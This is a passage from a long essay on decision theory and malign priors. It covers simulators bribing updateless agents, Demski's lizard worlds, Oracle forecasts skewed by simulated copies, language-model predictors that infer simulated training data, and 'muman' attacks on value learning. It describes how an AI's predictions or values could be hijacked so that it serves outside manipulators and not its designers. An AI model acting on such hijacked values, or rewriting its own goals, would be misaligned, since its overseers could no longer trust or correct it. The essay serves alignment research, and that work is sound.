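
A simulator with little prior weight can still bribe the agent if it can offer enough, unless there is a limit to how much the agent can value any outcome. For example, if no outcome can be worth more than 5,000 to the agent, a simulator with a weight below about 2% cannot offer enough to justify the sacrifice.

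An agent will accept smaller bribes if its prior gives too much weight to the simulator's worlds. Suppose those worlds should have a weight of 1%, but the prior gives them 10%. The agent then accepts the offer of 2,000, although at the correct weight this policy loses 79 units on average. Simulators therefore have a reason to look for agents with such priors, and Christiano's argument about the universal prior suggests that they would.

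An updateful agent with the same mistaken prior can be vulnerable too. According to one LessWrong commenter, an updateless agent overvalues the simulators' offer, while an updateful agent overestimates the probability that it is in one of their simulations.

But an updateful agent can sometimes correct the mistake. Suppose it sees something that would be a hundred times less likely in the simulator's worlds than outside them. Its odds of being in one of those worlds fall from 1:9 to 1:900, so the simulator would have to offer more than 90,000 to bribe it. The updateless agent sees the same thing but keeps its weight on those worlds at 10%, so it will still accept any offer above 900 that depends on what it does in this situation.

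This advantage disappears if the simulator has matched its copies' observations to the original's, because no observation can then lower the weight.

### Lizard worlds

Updating helps an agent most by letting it disregard worlds it can see it isn't in. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, uses such worlds to argue that an updateless agent may be unable to learn.

Demski imagines an agent whose prior assigns equal probability to living on Earth and living in Lizard World. The lizards admire updateful behaviour for its own sake. They will reward the agent greatly if its policy matches what an updateful agent would do, ignoring the incentive the lizards create. The agent then finds itself on Earth, where Omega's coin has come up tails and Omega asks for $100.

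A policy of paying would be worth $4,950 without the lizards, but it is worth half as much with them because Omega exists only on Earth. A policy of refusing earns nothing on Earth and has a 50% chance of earning the lizards' reward. The agent therefore refuses Omega if the reward is worth more than $4,950. If the lizards had a prior weight of only 1%, a reward worth $490,050 would cancel out Omega's offer.

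The agent can see that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards. An updateful agent would then ignore the lizards. An updateless agent can choose a different action for each observation, but that doesn't help, because the lizards in the other world base their reward on what the agent would do on Earth.

Demski thinks this is a serious problem because an agent needs a broad prior to learn. If the prior rules out a possibility, no amount of evidence can bring it back. But a broad prior such as the universal prior contains many strange worlds, and some of them will reward the agent for odd behaviour elsewhere. The usual claim that an updateless agent pays Omega assumes that none of these rewards outweighs Omega's.

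In Demski's other example, Omega comes back every week about the same coin toss and asks for another $100. It explains that on heads it would have paid $10,000 every week to someone who would have kept paying on tails. An updateless agent still gives heads a probability of one half, so it pays every week for as long as it can. After two years it has paid more than $10,000 over a coin toss that it has always known came up tails. Some readers thought the agent was right to pay, and Demski later conceded that the example persuades mainly those who already share the intuition.

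### Are lizards worse than gods?

Wei Dai replied that updateful agents can have the same trouble. An agent might start out fairly confident that a god who never intervenes on Earth will reward people after death for not eating apples. Nothing it sees will count against this, so it never eats apples. Dai suggested that a reasonable prior would give such gods and lizards very little weight. Dai sees working out what a reasonable prior contains as more a problem of philosophy than of learning.

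Demski agreed that an updateful agent has to deal with heaven and hell, but thought it was better equipped to do so. A hypothesis about an afterlife also predicts what the agent will see, and it loses probability when those predictions fail. A prior that favours simple hypotheses should either penalise the god for the extra description it needs or connect it sensibly to the evidence. The designers can also correct the agent directly if they see it overestimating the value of avoiding apples.

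None of this works well against lizards if the agent is updateless. The agent uses only the prior weight of the lizard hypothesis, which neither failed predictions nor direct correction can change. Favouring simple hypotheses may not help much, since the lizards could reward behaviour in a great many worlds, and the hypothesis would not need extra bits to pick out Earth. If the agent's utility has an upper limit, spreading rewards over so many worlds leaves less for its behaviour on Earth, but the lizards could get round this by rewarding only agents that behave as they wish in every world.

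Dai's answer would solve the problem for anyone with a good enough prior. No one has written down such a prior, and an updateless agent has to get its prior right at the start.

Another commenter argued that lizards should often cancel out. For each world that rewards an action there may be another that penalises it, and the agent's behaviour changes only if one side has more influence. Demski accepted that the original claim was too strong, but didn't expect everything to cancel. A small imbalance can change the agent's decision if the rewards are large. Suppose lizards with a weight of 1% offer the equivalent of $10 million for refusing Omega, and opposite lizards with a weight of 0.9% offer the same for paying. The net reward from the lizards for refusing is $10,000 in expected value, while Omega's offer is worth only about $4,860 after allowing for the chance that the agent is on Earth.

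One reader proposed ignoring strange worlds because thinking about them takes computing power. An agent with limited time should spend it on worlds that are more probable and easier to analyse, and lizards with similar limits would have the same reason not to think about Earth. Lizards with vastly more computing power could still think about Earth, but the agent would probably be unable to work out what they wanted. This argument may protect an agent that hasn't yet thought about lizards, but it gives less protection to one that has already worked out a particular offer and found it attractive.

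### Letting the agent revise its prior

*Open-minded updatelessness* lets an agent add new possibilities to its prior and reconsider its commitments. It also lets the agent reflect on what makes a prior reasonable. If the agent decides that its prior gave lizards far too much weight, it can lower that weight and reconsider their offer.

Demski defends this by asking what people should do if they knew exactly what they valued and could build an updateless AI to pursue it. They would want to give it their own prior, but they don't know precisely what that is. Suppose they had narrowed it down to two candidates, and an AI that weighted both equally would cause a catastrophe by the standards of the correct one. They would want the AI to find out which was correct and drop the other. People are also uncertain about which prior they endorse, so Demski thinks they should be equally willing to revise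 it.

A reader objected that an ordinary updateless agent can already do this. If a long computation would show which of two envelopes contains money, the agent can adopt the policy of running the computation and opening the envelope with the money. Demski agreed that this works when each hypothesis's utilities depend only on what happens if that hypothesis is true, but said it fails for "nosy-neighbour" hypotheses, whose utilities also depend on what happens if they are false.

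Demski also considers having the agent update on everything after a delay. With a one-year delay, if Omega visited every week about the same toss, the agent would pay for about a year, then accept that the coin had come up tails and stop, having lost about $5,200. The agent could still benefit from deals about recent coin tosses, and it would stop obeying the lizards once it had been on Earth for more than a year.

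Another possibility, which Scott Garrabrant and another researcher suggested, is to have the different branches bargain with each other. Demski gives a rough example in which Omega will visit five times and the agent starts with $500. The agent multiplies the amounts it would end up with on tails and on heads, and looks for the number of payments *k* that gives the highest product:

$$(500-100k)(500+10{,}000k)$$

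The best choice is to pay twice, which leaves $300 on tails and $20,500 on heads. Paying all five times would leave nothing on tails, so the product of the two amounts would be zero. An ordinary updateless agent would pay every time. Demski hopes that a similar rule could limit how much an agent gives up in other branches to benefit any one branch, but hasn't worked out the details.

All these remedies give up something that made updatelessness attractive. Before the coin toss, an agent that expects to update later would prefer to rewrite itself so that it never does. Demski's imaginary opponent adds that if an updateless agent does something odd on Earth, it has a good reason according to its own prior. Demski answers that such a reason is good only if the prior is good.

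Demski also questioned whether an updateless agent would want to stay as it is, since no one had proved this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched some basic results about when agents keep their properties over time, including agents that use several versions of updateless decision theory. Any such result depends on assumptions. For example, one commenter doubts that a person's decision to program an AI to do something is connected to the rest of the world in the same way as the AI's own decision to do it a thousand years later.

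Martín Soto objects that an agent can't tell in advance which revisions are safe. A simulator could reward or punish it for changing its mind about which prior to endorse, just as it could for updating on a coin toss. Demski is willing to assume this doesn't happen, as long as the agent would still behave sensibly if it did. Demski also thinks an agent facing many similar problems could update in some and not in others. Soto replies that the agent still faces the full trade-off in each problem.

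The remedies could also weaken the agent's defence against threats. An agent that updates with a delay will eventually accept that a threat has been made, and from then on it ignores the cases in which refusing would have prevented the threat. A simulator that knew the length of the delay could wait until it had passed. Becoming aware of new possibilities is also risky, because an agent that has never thought of simulators can't accept their bribes, but once it adds them to its prior it may find a bribe worth taking.

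### Learning first

Cole Wyeth thinks the mistake is to make an agent updateless too early. Wyeth's *Pitfalls of building UDT agents* (2025; UDT is updateless decision theory) describes such an agent as giving up resources for the sake of universes that its designers already know are not theirs. It never stops doing this, because it never updates its prior on evidence. Wyeth considers this malign in about the same sense as the universal prior, and a failure of alignment even if the agent becomes powerful enough to spare the resources.

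Supporters of updatelessness ask why anyone should build an agent that updates if it will want to stop as soon as it can. Wyeth answers that the agent will want to stop updating only for future decisions and has no strong reason to undo what it has already learned. An agent could therefore learn about its world first and then become updateless, with its beliefs at that point as the new prior. In the earlier example, an agent that did this after seeing the unlikely evidence would keep a weight of about 0.11%, and the simulator would have to offer more than 90,000 instead of 900.

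Wyeth wants AIs to keep updating at least until they know as much as their designers. One way is to prevent them from changing their own code until they reach roughly human intelligence. Another is to design them not to want to change it, perhaps by giving them a prior that makes them cautious about doing so or by having them trust only their designers to do it. Wyeth similarly advises people who are thinking of becoming updateless to start from fairly recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know at that moment.

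Learning about the world before becoming updateless works well against lizards, whose world looks nothing like Earth. It helps much less against a simulator whose copies of the agent see exactly what the original sees, and it can make matters worse if the agent updates on its own existence before becoming updateless.

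## Can an agent refuse to be moved by its own beliefs?

To refuse a threat, an agent has to know that someone is making one. In the earlier examples, the agent knew that a simulator might exist and what the simulator wanted, so it only had to choose a policy. But an agent's idea of its situation comes from its prior and its observations, and simulators may have influenced that idea too. In the comments on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, two readers disagreed about whether a better decision theory would help.

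### Do simulators invade only the priors of agents that obey?

One commenter suspected that malign priors are more a problem of decision theory than of belief. The commenter would refuse to do what the simulators wanted, and expected that the simulators would then have no reason to invade the prior. This is the deterrence argument again, except that refusal is also meant to make the agent less likely to be a simulated copy, and so to change what it believes.

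A critic asked where the agent gets its model of the decision problem. In a textbook problem, the author supplies the model, so the agent knows that there is a predictor and how it will react. A real agent has to learn what kind of world it is in, and what it learns depends on its prior. If the prior is malign, the model may be wrong before the agent applies any decision theory. The agent treats a malign hypothesis as a belief about the world rather than as an enemy. It can't protect itself by deciding that its beliefs are malign, because that would be another belief from the same prior.

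The defender of refusal answered that the agent's model of the world includes a rough model of the agent itself, which affects the worlds it expects to be in. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that follows a logical decision theory and takes only the opaque box thinks it very unlikely that the predictor left that box empty. Similarly, an agent sure that it will ignore simulators should think it unlikely that any of them are running copies of it.

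### An attempt to formalise the argument

The defender then tried to write this down. Let *A* be the agent and *O* its observations so far. *M* is an agent with different aims that could exist in a much simpler world. Write *w*<sub>real</sub> for the real world and *w*<sub>M</sub> for a world in which *M* has simulated all of *A*'s observations in order to invade its prior. *M* is malign with respect to *A* if

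$$P(w_{\text{real}}\mid O)<P(w_{M}\mid O)$$

*M* will go to this trouble only if it expects to gain some influence over *A*. The defender therefore made the probabilities depend on a further term, *L*, which stands for how *A* reasons about its decision. The probability of *w*<sub>M</sub> is highest when *L* takes *M*'s simulation into account. If *L* ignores the simulation, *M* has nothing to gain, and so

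$$P(w_{M}\mid O,L_{\text{ignore}})=0<P(w_{\text{real}}\mid O,L_{\text{ignore}})$$

The real world is now the more probable one, and *M* is no longer malign.

The zero depends on every simulator predicting *A* perfectly and giving up if it expects a refusal. Suppose instead that a fraction *q* of simulators are committed and run their copies whatever *A* does. If the odds for *w*<sub>M</sub> would be 999 to 1 for an obedient agent, they fall to 999*q* to 1 for one that refuses. With *q* at 0.1 the odds are still about 100 to 1, and the real world is more probable only if *q* is below about 0.1%. Refusing threats was worthwhile in the earlier game whenever *q* was below one half, so an agent can have good reason to refuse and still be nearly certain that it is a copy.

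A larger gap is that nobody has defined *L*. The defender called it a "logical counterfactual operation", but it appears to the right of the conditioning bar, where a probability formula needs something that can be true or false. The critic understood a logical counterfactual as a model of the world in which someone changes one fact and works out the consequences, but couldn't tell which fact *L* was supposed to change. The critic also didn't see how *A* could ignore the simulation, because an agent choosing an action has to rely on its world model's predictions. The defender replied that everyone involved knew logical counterfactuals had no formal definition, and that they shouldn't expect one in a comment.

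Functional decision theory suggests one way to fill the gap. The fact to change would be the output of *A*'s decision function, and ignoring *M* would mean doing whatever would be best if *M* had never simulated anyone. But following this policy requires *A* to identify and exclude the hypotheses that involve *M*. It can do that if it already has a hypothesis about a simulator with 999 copies. The critic argued that the hypothesis may not take that form in a malign prior.

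### When the agent can't see a threatener

The defender had imagined an agent going about its daily life when it starts to wonder whether an evil demon is simulating it and will punish it enormously for disobeying. The critic suggested leaving out the demon and supposing instead that the agent's world model is a black box that suddenly starts to predict that most of the available actions will lead to a loss of ten billion units. According to the critic, this is what it is like to have malign hypotheses in a world model, and the agent doesn't need to believe anything about simulations.

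This agent expects disaster unless it takes one of a few actions, but there is nobody for it to refuse. A real emergency could produce the same forecast. Someone in a burning building should expect almost every action except leaving to end badly, and an agent whose policy was to ignore such forecasts would stay inside.

The agent could try to set its policy by how often such warnings are fabricated. Suppose it loses 1,000 units when it ignores a true warning and 100 when it obeys a fabricated one. Ignoring warnings is then better only if fabricated ones are more than ten times as common as true ones. But the agent's only estimate of this ratio comes from the same world model. If simulators have corrupted the model, they may have corrupted the estimate too.

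A participant in the 2024 discussion of nostalgebraist's objection gave a more concrete example. The agent's predictor forecasts that empty space will collapse into a different physical state within five minutes, destroying everything, unless the agent performs a sequence of actions that happens to rewrite its utility function. The original agent believes the prediction and rewrites itself, although its universe was never in danger.

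That participant still thought a good decision theory would help. In their view, the agent is manipulated because it acts on its best guesses about which universe it is in without examining what happens inside those universes. A more careful agent would examine them, find that the inhabitants had chosen the prediction to manipulate someone, and discard the prediction.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because each fits a different kind of agent. An agent that can trace a forecast back to the people who chose it can treat the forecast as a threat and ask what they would have done if they had expected a refusal, but an agent that sees only the forecast can't ask this. The formula for an updateless agent assumes the first kind, since the term *U*(*w*, π) requires the agent to know how each world turns out under each policy, including what any simulators there would do. Real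 reasoners with large learned models of the world usually can't know that much.

### Would simulators leave the prior alone?

nostalgebraist suggested that good decision theory could also stop the manipulation at its source. If everything that exists is computable, the simulators live inside some program too. They want to know which one, and they don't want anyone to mislead them about it. When a civilisation decides whether to manipulate others, it is in effect deciding for every civilisation that reasons as it does. If it chooses to manipulate, it should expect others to manipulate it, and it also has to spend resources on doing so. If it chooses not to, the others won't either, and they can all use the universal prior without checking it for manipulation.

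Nostalgebraist thought a civilisation would gain nothing by being the one exception if its targets reason about other universes only in general terms. Such targets consider what civilisations usually do without examining any particular one, so they wouldn't notice the exception.

The other participant agreed that probably nobody is manipulating the universal prior, but for a different reason. Powerful agents, or their designers, foresee the danger and don't use the prior unfiltered, which leaves few victims. There might still be whole worlds of agents that never learned good decision theory. An agent is worth manipulating only if it can do something with large consequences, is smart enough to think of simulators, and isn't smart enough to ignore blackmail. The participant expected many people to give in if they came to believe in such simulators.

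nostalgebraist's argument depends on the simulators and their targets being in much the same position. A civilisation that had already secured its own reasoning would have little to fear from manipulation, and could still gain by manipulating others. Newly built AI systems would be tempting targets for it, because they might control a great deal before anyone had checked how they reason.

### Why a forecaster has nothing to refuse

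The critic's argument is strongest for systems that only make predictions. Matolcsi's Oracle, which advised humanity to give up territory to an alien civilisation, reported its predictions honestly throughout. It expected the simulators to show its copies an approving president after a surrender and a disapproving one after a war.

Nobody threatened the Oracle or offered it anything. A simulator can make the prediction it wants come true, so it doesn't need to punish or reward a forecaster's copies.

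Suppose the original's president has a 10% chance of approving of a surrender, and 999 copies will all see the president approve. If the Oracle weights each instance equally, it will put the chance of approval at about 99.9%. Refusing would presumably mean reporting 10% anyway. We can compare the two forecasts by their squared error, counting approval as 1 and disapproval as 0, so lower scores are better.

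| Forecast | Error for each copy | Expected error for the original | Average over all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.898 | 0.0009 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.809 |

The manipulated forecast has a much lower average error, so an Oracle that only minimizes error will give it. Choosing a policy in advance doesn't change this, because simulators make the world easier to predict. Even if simulators would never copy an Oracle known to report 10%, that Oracle's expected error would be 0.09, about a hundred times the average error of the Oracle that lets simulators manipulate it.

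An Oracle that added up its errors would prefer to have no copies, because its total error would be 0.09 instead of about 0.9. But for the same reason, it would prefer that nobody ask it anything. Neither Oracle cares that the humans lose their territory. To refuse for the humans' sake, an Oracle would have to care about what they do with its forecasts, so it would no longer be only a forecaster.

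### How strongly would the forecast change?

The 99.9% figure assumes that the copies certainly exist. Suppose the Oracle thinks there is only a 1% chance that they do. If it doesn't update on its own existence, the chance it gives to an approving president rises only from 10% to about 11%. If it follows the self-indication assumption, which favours worlds with more instances of itself, it becomes about 91% sure of being a copy and reports about 92%. A forecaster's vulnerability therefore depends heavily on how it reasons about its own existence.

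The simulators may also disagree with each other. Suppose that 60% of the copies belong to simulators who favour the aliens and 40% to simulators who favour the humans. In base reality, the president has a 90% chance of approving of a war and a 10% chance of approving of a surrender. If the copies certainly exist, the Oracle will report about a 60% chance of approval for a surrender and 40% for a war. Humans who choose the option with the higher number will surrender. With these figures, the aliens' supporters need only slightly more than 50.04% of the copies to reverse the advice. One commenter doubted that anyone could infer what simulators want. Wyeth replied that simulators might have similar enough values to push in one direction even if they didn't coordinate.

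Equal weighting also fails in an infinite universe, where infinitely many instances may see each outcome, so the forecaster needs another rule for weighting its instances. The universal prior provides one, giving more weight to instances that are easier to describe. Under this rule, simulators might need only one copy, provided they put it somewhere easy to describe. Matolcsi finds it very strange that a moment should count for more because it is easier to describe. A friend who accepts this once remarked that we must count for much more since humanity created the hottest object in the known universe, because a conspicuous object makes everything near it easier to describe.

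### Language models as forecasters

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, described the same risk for large language models. They proposed treating such a model as a predictor of what a set of "cameras" will show, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into text on the internet and then into training data. Users could give the model the beginning of a document, such as a report of human research on AI safety, and have it predict the rest, including the results.

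The danger is that the model may infer that a simulation produced its training data. It could then predict that the simulators are about to alter the world, and whoever ran such simulations could make it predict almost anything. Hubinger and colleagues identified two ways the model could reach this conclusion. It might judge from the start that its data is probably simulated, for instance because it predicts that a future AI will run many simulations to influence it. Or users might ask it to assume something so unlikely that a simulation becomes the best explanation.

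The second way limits what users can safely ask for. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million probability to its data coming from a simulation, and predicts that simulators would certainly show it a complete solution to some famous problem. If the chance of such a solution appearing without a simulation is one in a hundred million, then after seeing the solution, the model should assign odds of about 100 to 1 in favour of a simulation. It will then continue the document as it predicts the simulators would.

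Adding detail to the request doesn't help, because a simulation could contain the same detail. Hubinger and colleagues also worried that the model might attribute impressive documents to a dangerous AI in the real world. Users can make that explanation less likely by asking about the past, when such AIs were less likely to exist. The researchers knew of no similar way to make a simulation less likely.

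One proposed safeguard could make the problem worse. To stop the model from making predictions that come true only because people read them, users could commit to ignoring its output whenever a random number generator produced a certain number, then ask it to predict what happens when that number comes up. But such a convenient random number might make the model suspect a simulation.

Whether a model predicts what simulated cameras would show depends largely on how it represents its own cameras. If its representation is fixed and correctly identifies them as particular physical processes in our world, it does not need to predict what simulated cameras would show, because those are different cameras. If it treats the source of its data as unknown and considers every possible explanation, as the universal prior does, simulated cameras are among the possibilities. A model could do well in training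 without considering simulations, so it might not use any capacity on them. But a model that had learned a very general way of searching for explanations would consider them anyway.

Hubinger and colleagues also considered a model that represents the possibility of simulators but, as a matter of policy, doesn't let it affect its predictions, as an agent might refuse to give in to blackmail. They thought this would be hard to achieve in a pure predictor because it would probably require training something more like an agent. They had chosen predictors over agents because they expected predictors to be easier to make safe. They also doubted that developers could control which decision theory a predictor learned, and weren't sure that decision theory applied to how a predictor relates to its own predictions.

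The paper dates from January 2023, and its examples come from versions of GPT-3.5. Its argument applies to models that only predict, and the researchers were already unsure whether a language model remains a predictor after further training on human feedback. In 2024 the participant who described the collapse of empty space thought that a generally intelligent AI based on a language model and further trained by reinforcement learning would probably not reason naively about which universe it is in. The participant thought that, with a good decision theory, it could discard manipulative hypotheses as people do. Matolcsi, also in 2024, thought the problem probably wouldn't matter in the real world for some time, and that more ordinary problems would make a truthful Oracle hard to build and its predictions dangerous to rely on.

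### Who should do the refusing?

Refusal works best against an attack like Yudkowsky and Soares's mechanical blackmail. There, the victim knows that someone is demanding something, and the blackmailer wants to change a choice that the victim controls and would give up if she expected a refusal. But the black-box agent doesn't know that anyone is demanding anything, and committed simulators wouldn't give up even if they expected a refusal. A simulator that targets a forecaster wants to change a prediction, and the forecaster can't adjust its predictions to suit a policy and stay accurate.

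Many systems combine a forecaster with someone who acts on its forecasts. In Matolcsi's story, the humans choose between war and surrender, and they could adopt the policy of refusal themselves. If simulators expected the humans to ignore any forecast that resulted from the Oracle's beliefs about simulators, they would have no reason to run copies of the Oracle to influence that choice. The Oracle might then foresee this and make an ordinary forecast.

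For this to work, the humans would have to know why the Oracle expected the president to approve. In the story they receive only two probabilities, which could equally well have come from an accurate assessment of the aliens' military strength. If the humans ignored every forecast that surprised them, they would be safe from the simulators, but they would lose most of the benefit of the Oracle.

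## What happens if the agent has to learn what it values?

The humans in Matolcsi's story at least know that they want to keep their territory. An AI may have to learn what to want by observing people, because nobody knows how to write down human values in full. Stake weighting then protects it much less. An agent using stake weighting acts for the base world because its choices matter more there, but how much a choice matters depends on the agent's utility function, so an agent that is unsure of its utility function is also unsure of the stakes.

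The commenter who made the point about utility variance on Christiano's 2016 post, apparently the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, also raised this objection. An agent that doesn't know its utility function needs a process for learning it, and a simulator can attack that process.

### Humans and mumans

In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers specify rewards and the agent looks for behaviour that earns them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from the behaviour. The agent watches a teacher, usually a person, and infers which utility function *U* would explain what the teacher does:

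$$P(U\mid\text{behaviour})\propto P(\text{behaviour}\mid U)\,P(U)$$

Suppose the agent thinks its teacher is equally likely to prefer tea or coffee. A tea drinker would walk to a distant shop for tea on 90% of mornings, and a coffee drinker on 10%. After seeing one such walk, the agent puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of tea, and after three it puts them at 729 to 1, so it starts fetching tea.

This works only if the agent is right about what its teacher is. The commenter imagined a distant superintelligence, Mu, that simulates the agent together with its teacher. Mu wants the agent to believe that the apparent human is a "muman", a being with Mu's values that pretends to be human in order to take over the learning process. A muman behaves exactly as a human would, so the agent's observations are equally probable under both hypotheses, and watching for longer doesn't change the odds. If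 Mu simulates 999 copies of the agent, and the agent gives equal weight to being the original or any one of the copies, it is 99.9% sure that its teacher is a muman and that it should want what Mu wants.

Yudkowsky's fake programmers work in the same way. The muman example shows that the trick can also work on an updateless agent. In the earlier example, the agent kept control of its resources because control was worth 100 in the base world and a simulated reward was worth only 0.001. Now suppose control of the base world is worth 100 under whichever values the agent serves. Mu runs the simulations because its values concern the base world, and the original agent follows the same policy as its copies. If the agent averages over its thousand possible teachers, a policy of serving humans is worth 0.001 × 100, or 0.1, and a policy of serving Mu is worth 0.999 × 100, or 99.9. Stake weighting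 no longer helps, because the stakes are in the base world under both sets of values.

A policy of refusing threats doesn't help either. Mu hasn't demanded anything, and as far as the agent can tell, serving Mu is what its designers built it to do.

Christiano agreed that updateless decision theory fixes only some of the problems, because every plausible method for working out a utility function still relies on something like the universal prior. He and the commenter may have differed about how serious this is. The commenter expected the problem to arise in most realistic AI designs, since any AI has to reason abstractly about an environment too complex for it to simulate. Christiano thought a deeper understanding might make the problem disappear, but accepted that for now it would probably prevent any formal analysis of an AI.

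### Learning as if outside the simulation

A later reader of this exchange didn't see why the attack would work. Mu can tamper only with the teachers it simulates. If every instance learns as though it were outside the simulation, the copies will learn the wrong values, but the original will learn the right ones because it is watching a real human. On this view, Mu can influence the original only if the original takes Mu into account.

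To follow this policy, the agent needs a formal definition of which hypotheses to ignore, and nobody has supplied one. The reader came to accept this difficulty after wondering whether uncertainty about values might be an obstacle, since an agent that doesn't know what it values can't rule out that it cares about the simulators.

Simulators may appear only when a program runs, so a filter can't rely on inspecting the program's code. A filter that excluded every program in which intelligent life appears would also exclude the real world, while one that excluded computer simulations would miss simulators who use real planets, as Dai's do. Jessica Taylor's *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* calls such planets "zoos".

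Taylor considered weighting hypotheses by importance instead of filtering them, since a natural Earth has more influence over the universe than a zoo does. But someone would have to specify which parts of the universe are important before the AI had learned anything about it. If they overrated a region of space, the aliens could exploit the error by giving their zoos access to that region. Taylor and Christiano were both pessimistic about getting the specification right.

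A commenter on Taylor's post, apparently Kosoy again, pointed out that nobody needs to define importance by hand, because an agent with the correct utility function would work it out. But the problem remains if the agent learns its utility function by watching a teacher, because aliens who can distort its predictions about the teacher can distort the utility function too.

### Puppies and rainbows

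Even without simulators, it isn't obvious that an updateless agent can learn values, because it never revises its prior. Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) tests this with an example. People about to build a superintelligent AI have narrowed human values down to either puppies or rainbows, which they consider equally likely. Within three seconds of starting up, the AI will be able to tell which is correct. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows. Filling it with puppies is worth 90 if humans value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Making the wrong thing is worth nothing.

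| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Each hypothesis values both worlds equally |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what humans value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what humans don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the first column, always making rainbows earns 100 half the time and so averages 50. Making whatever humans turn out to value earns 100 half the time and 90 the other half, so it averages 95. The updateless agent therefore chooses the policy that responds to the evidence, which means that it in effect learns.

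In the second column, rainbows that the agent would make in the puppy world also count under the rainbow hypothesis, and puppies it would make in the rainbow world count under the puppy hypothesis. Always making rainbows now earns 200 if humans value rainbows, so it is worth 100. Learning is still worth 95, because an agent that learns makes rainbows only in the rainbow world and puppies only in the puppy world. The updateless agent therefore makes rainbows, even when it has conclusive evidence that humans value puppies. Demski calls hypotheses of this kind *nosy neighbours*, a name from a researcher known as Diffractor.

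At even odds, the rainbow hypothesis has to be very nosy to prevent learning. Let *r* be its prior weight, and suppose it values rainbows in the other world at a fraction λ of their value in its own. Always making rainbows is then worth 100*r*(1 + λ), and learning is worth 100*r* + 90(1 − *r*), so the agent ignores the evidence when

$$\lambda>0.9\times\frac{1-r}{r}$$

λ must be above 0.9 if *r* is 0.5, but only above 0.225 if *r* is 0.8. Whether the puppy hypothesis is nosy makes no difference here.

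Mu's values are nosy, since Mu runs its copies to change a world outside the simulation. An updateless agent might therefore serve Mu even if it could tell humans from mumans. Suppose its prior gives 60% weight to Mu's values being the right ones to serve, and control of the base world is again worth 100 by either set of values. Serving Mu in the base world is then worth 60, and serving humans is worth 40. An updateful agent that saw proof that its teacher is human would drop Mu's values, but an updateless one would still compare 60 with 40 and serve Mu.

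### Do nosy values make sense?

A hypothesis about values arguably can't count what happens in worlds where it is false. A utility function scores a world by the facts in that world, and the puppy hypothesis applies only where humans value puppies, so it seems unable to count puppies anywhere else. A reader of Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) gave the example of an AI unsure whether it values paperclips or staples. A nosy hypothesis would amount to "I value paperclips, even in the world where I value staples", and the reader couldn't see how that made sense.

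Demski answers that one world can contain information about another. Someone in the puppy world might run a detailed simulation of the rainbow world, and a utility function could count the puppies in that simulation. If mathematical statements are simply true or false, nobody has to run the simulation, because mathematics contains a description of both worlds. A person who cares about what happens in Conway's Game of Life in the abstract, and not just on particular computers, has nosy values.

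A hypothesis can also be nosy because of what it predicts. For example, the puppy world might contain an Omega that simulates what the agent does in the rainbow world and creates or destroys puppies depending on the result. An agent that cares only about puppies in its own world would then have a reason to care what it does in other worlds. Lizard worlds affect an updateless agent in the same way.

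Demski's argument works even if nosy hypotheses aren't sensible, because a broad prior includes nonsense too. The designers could give every nosy hypothesis a probability of zero, but Demski thinks human values may be nosy. Demski calls values that aren't nosy "nice neighbours". One reader thought this was a bad name because people with such values wouldn't care if everyone around them were being tortured.

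Another reader accepted that nosy values make sense but denied that they cause a problem. The reader argued that if each hypothesis gives both worlds equal weight, the agent should make rainbows in either world because they take fewer resources. Demski replied that this depends on what the 50% means. If it describes what people want, then rainbows are the right choice. If it describes people's uncertainty about values they already have, always making rainbows is a catastrophe for people who value puppies, and the AI could have avoided it by checking which they value.

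Demski thought the main question was whether an agent should always maximise its explicit estimate of expected utility, or should sometimes prefer an option that it knows is better by its true values, whatever they are. The example doesn't quite offer such an option, because under nosy rainbow values learning scores 100 and always making rainbows scores 200. Learning only guarantees that both sets of values get something.

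*Geometric UDT* gets this guarantee by treating the choice of policy as a bargain between the value hypotheses, like the bargain between branches in Demski's earlier example. The baseline for each hypothesis is the score an updateful agent would get under it, and the AI looks for the policy that maximises the product of the gains above these baselines. In the nosy example, an updateful agent scores 100 under the rainbow hypothesis and 90 under the puppy hypothesis. Any policy that scores higher under one scores lower under the other, so the AI keeps learning.

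The method has trouble when two hypotheses about the agent's values are exactly opposed, because no policy can benefit both and the product of the gains can't rise above zero. It also helps little against mumans, because an updateful agent that is 99.9% sure it should serve Mu would do so, and a negotiation that starts from that outcome can't leave Mu's values worse off.

In December 2025, a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, apparently also by Kosoy, argued that no agent can both learn and be perfectly updateless, and recommended being updateless about physics while learning about logic. Learning only about logic may not be enough for value learning, because what a particular teacher wants seems to be at least partly a fact about the physical world.

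### Learning only the means

The commenter on Taylor's post proposed a more cautious kind of inverse reinforcement learning. A malicious hypothesis loses weight whenever it makes a wrong prediction about the teacher, so it has to agree with the correct hypothesis most of the time. But simulators can delay the first disagreement for longer than the designers are likely to wait, so a long period of observation does not by itself protect against them. Even one disagreement may be too many if it leads the AI to do something irreversible, as Kosoy points out in the podcast interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (AXRP, 2022).

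Under the proposal, the agent gives very little weight to the times about which its hypotheses disagree. It could judge a plan by

$$\sum_t \gamma_t\,u_t$$

where *u*ₜ is how well things go at time *t*. The factor γₜ is close to 1 if the hypotheses make the same prediction about the teacher at that time, and close to 0 if they don't.

In this way the agent learns the teacher's *instrumental goals*, the things the teacher wants as a means to something else. Suppose the teacher stores seed corn for the winter. Under the human hypothesis, the teacher will use the harvest to feed a village, and under the muman hypothesis, for some purpose of Mu's. Under both, the teacher will keep the seed dry until spring, so the agent can help with that before it knows who the harvest is for. In the base world this help goes to a real human. The commenter thought such a procedure would plausibly work and lead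 to good behaviour, leaving aside problems unrelated to simulators, but offered no proof.

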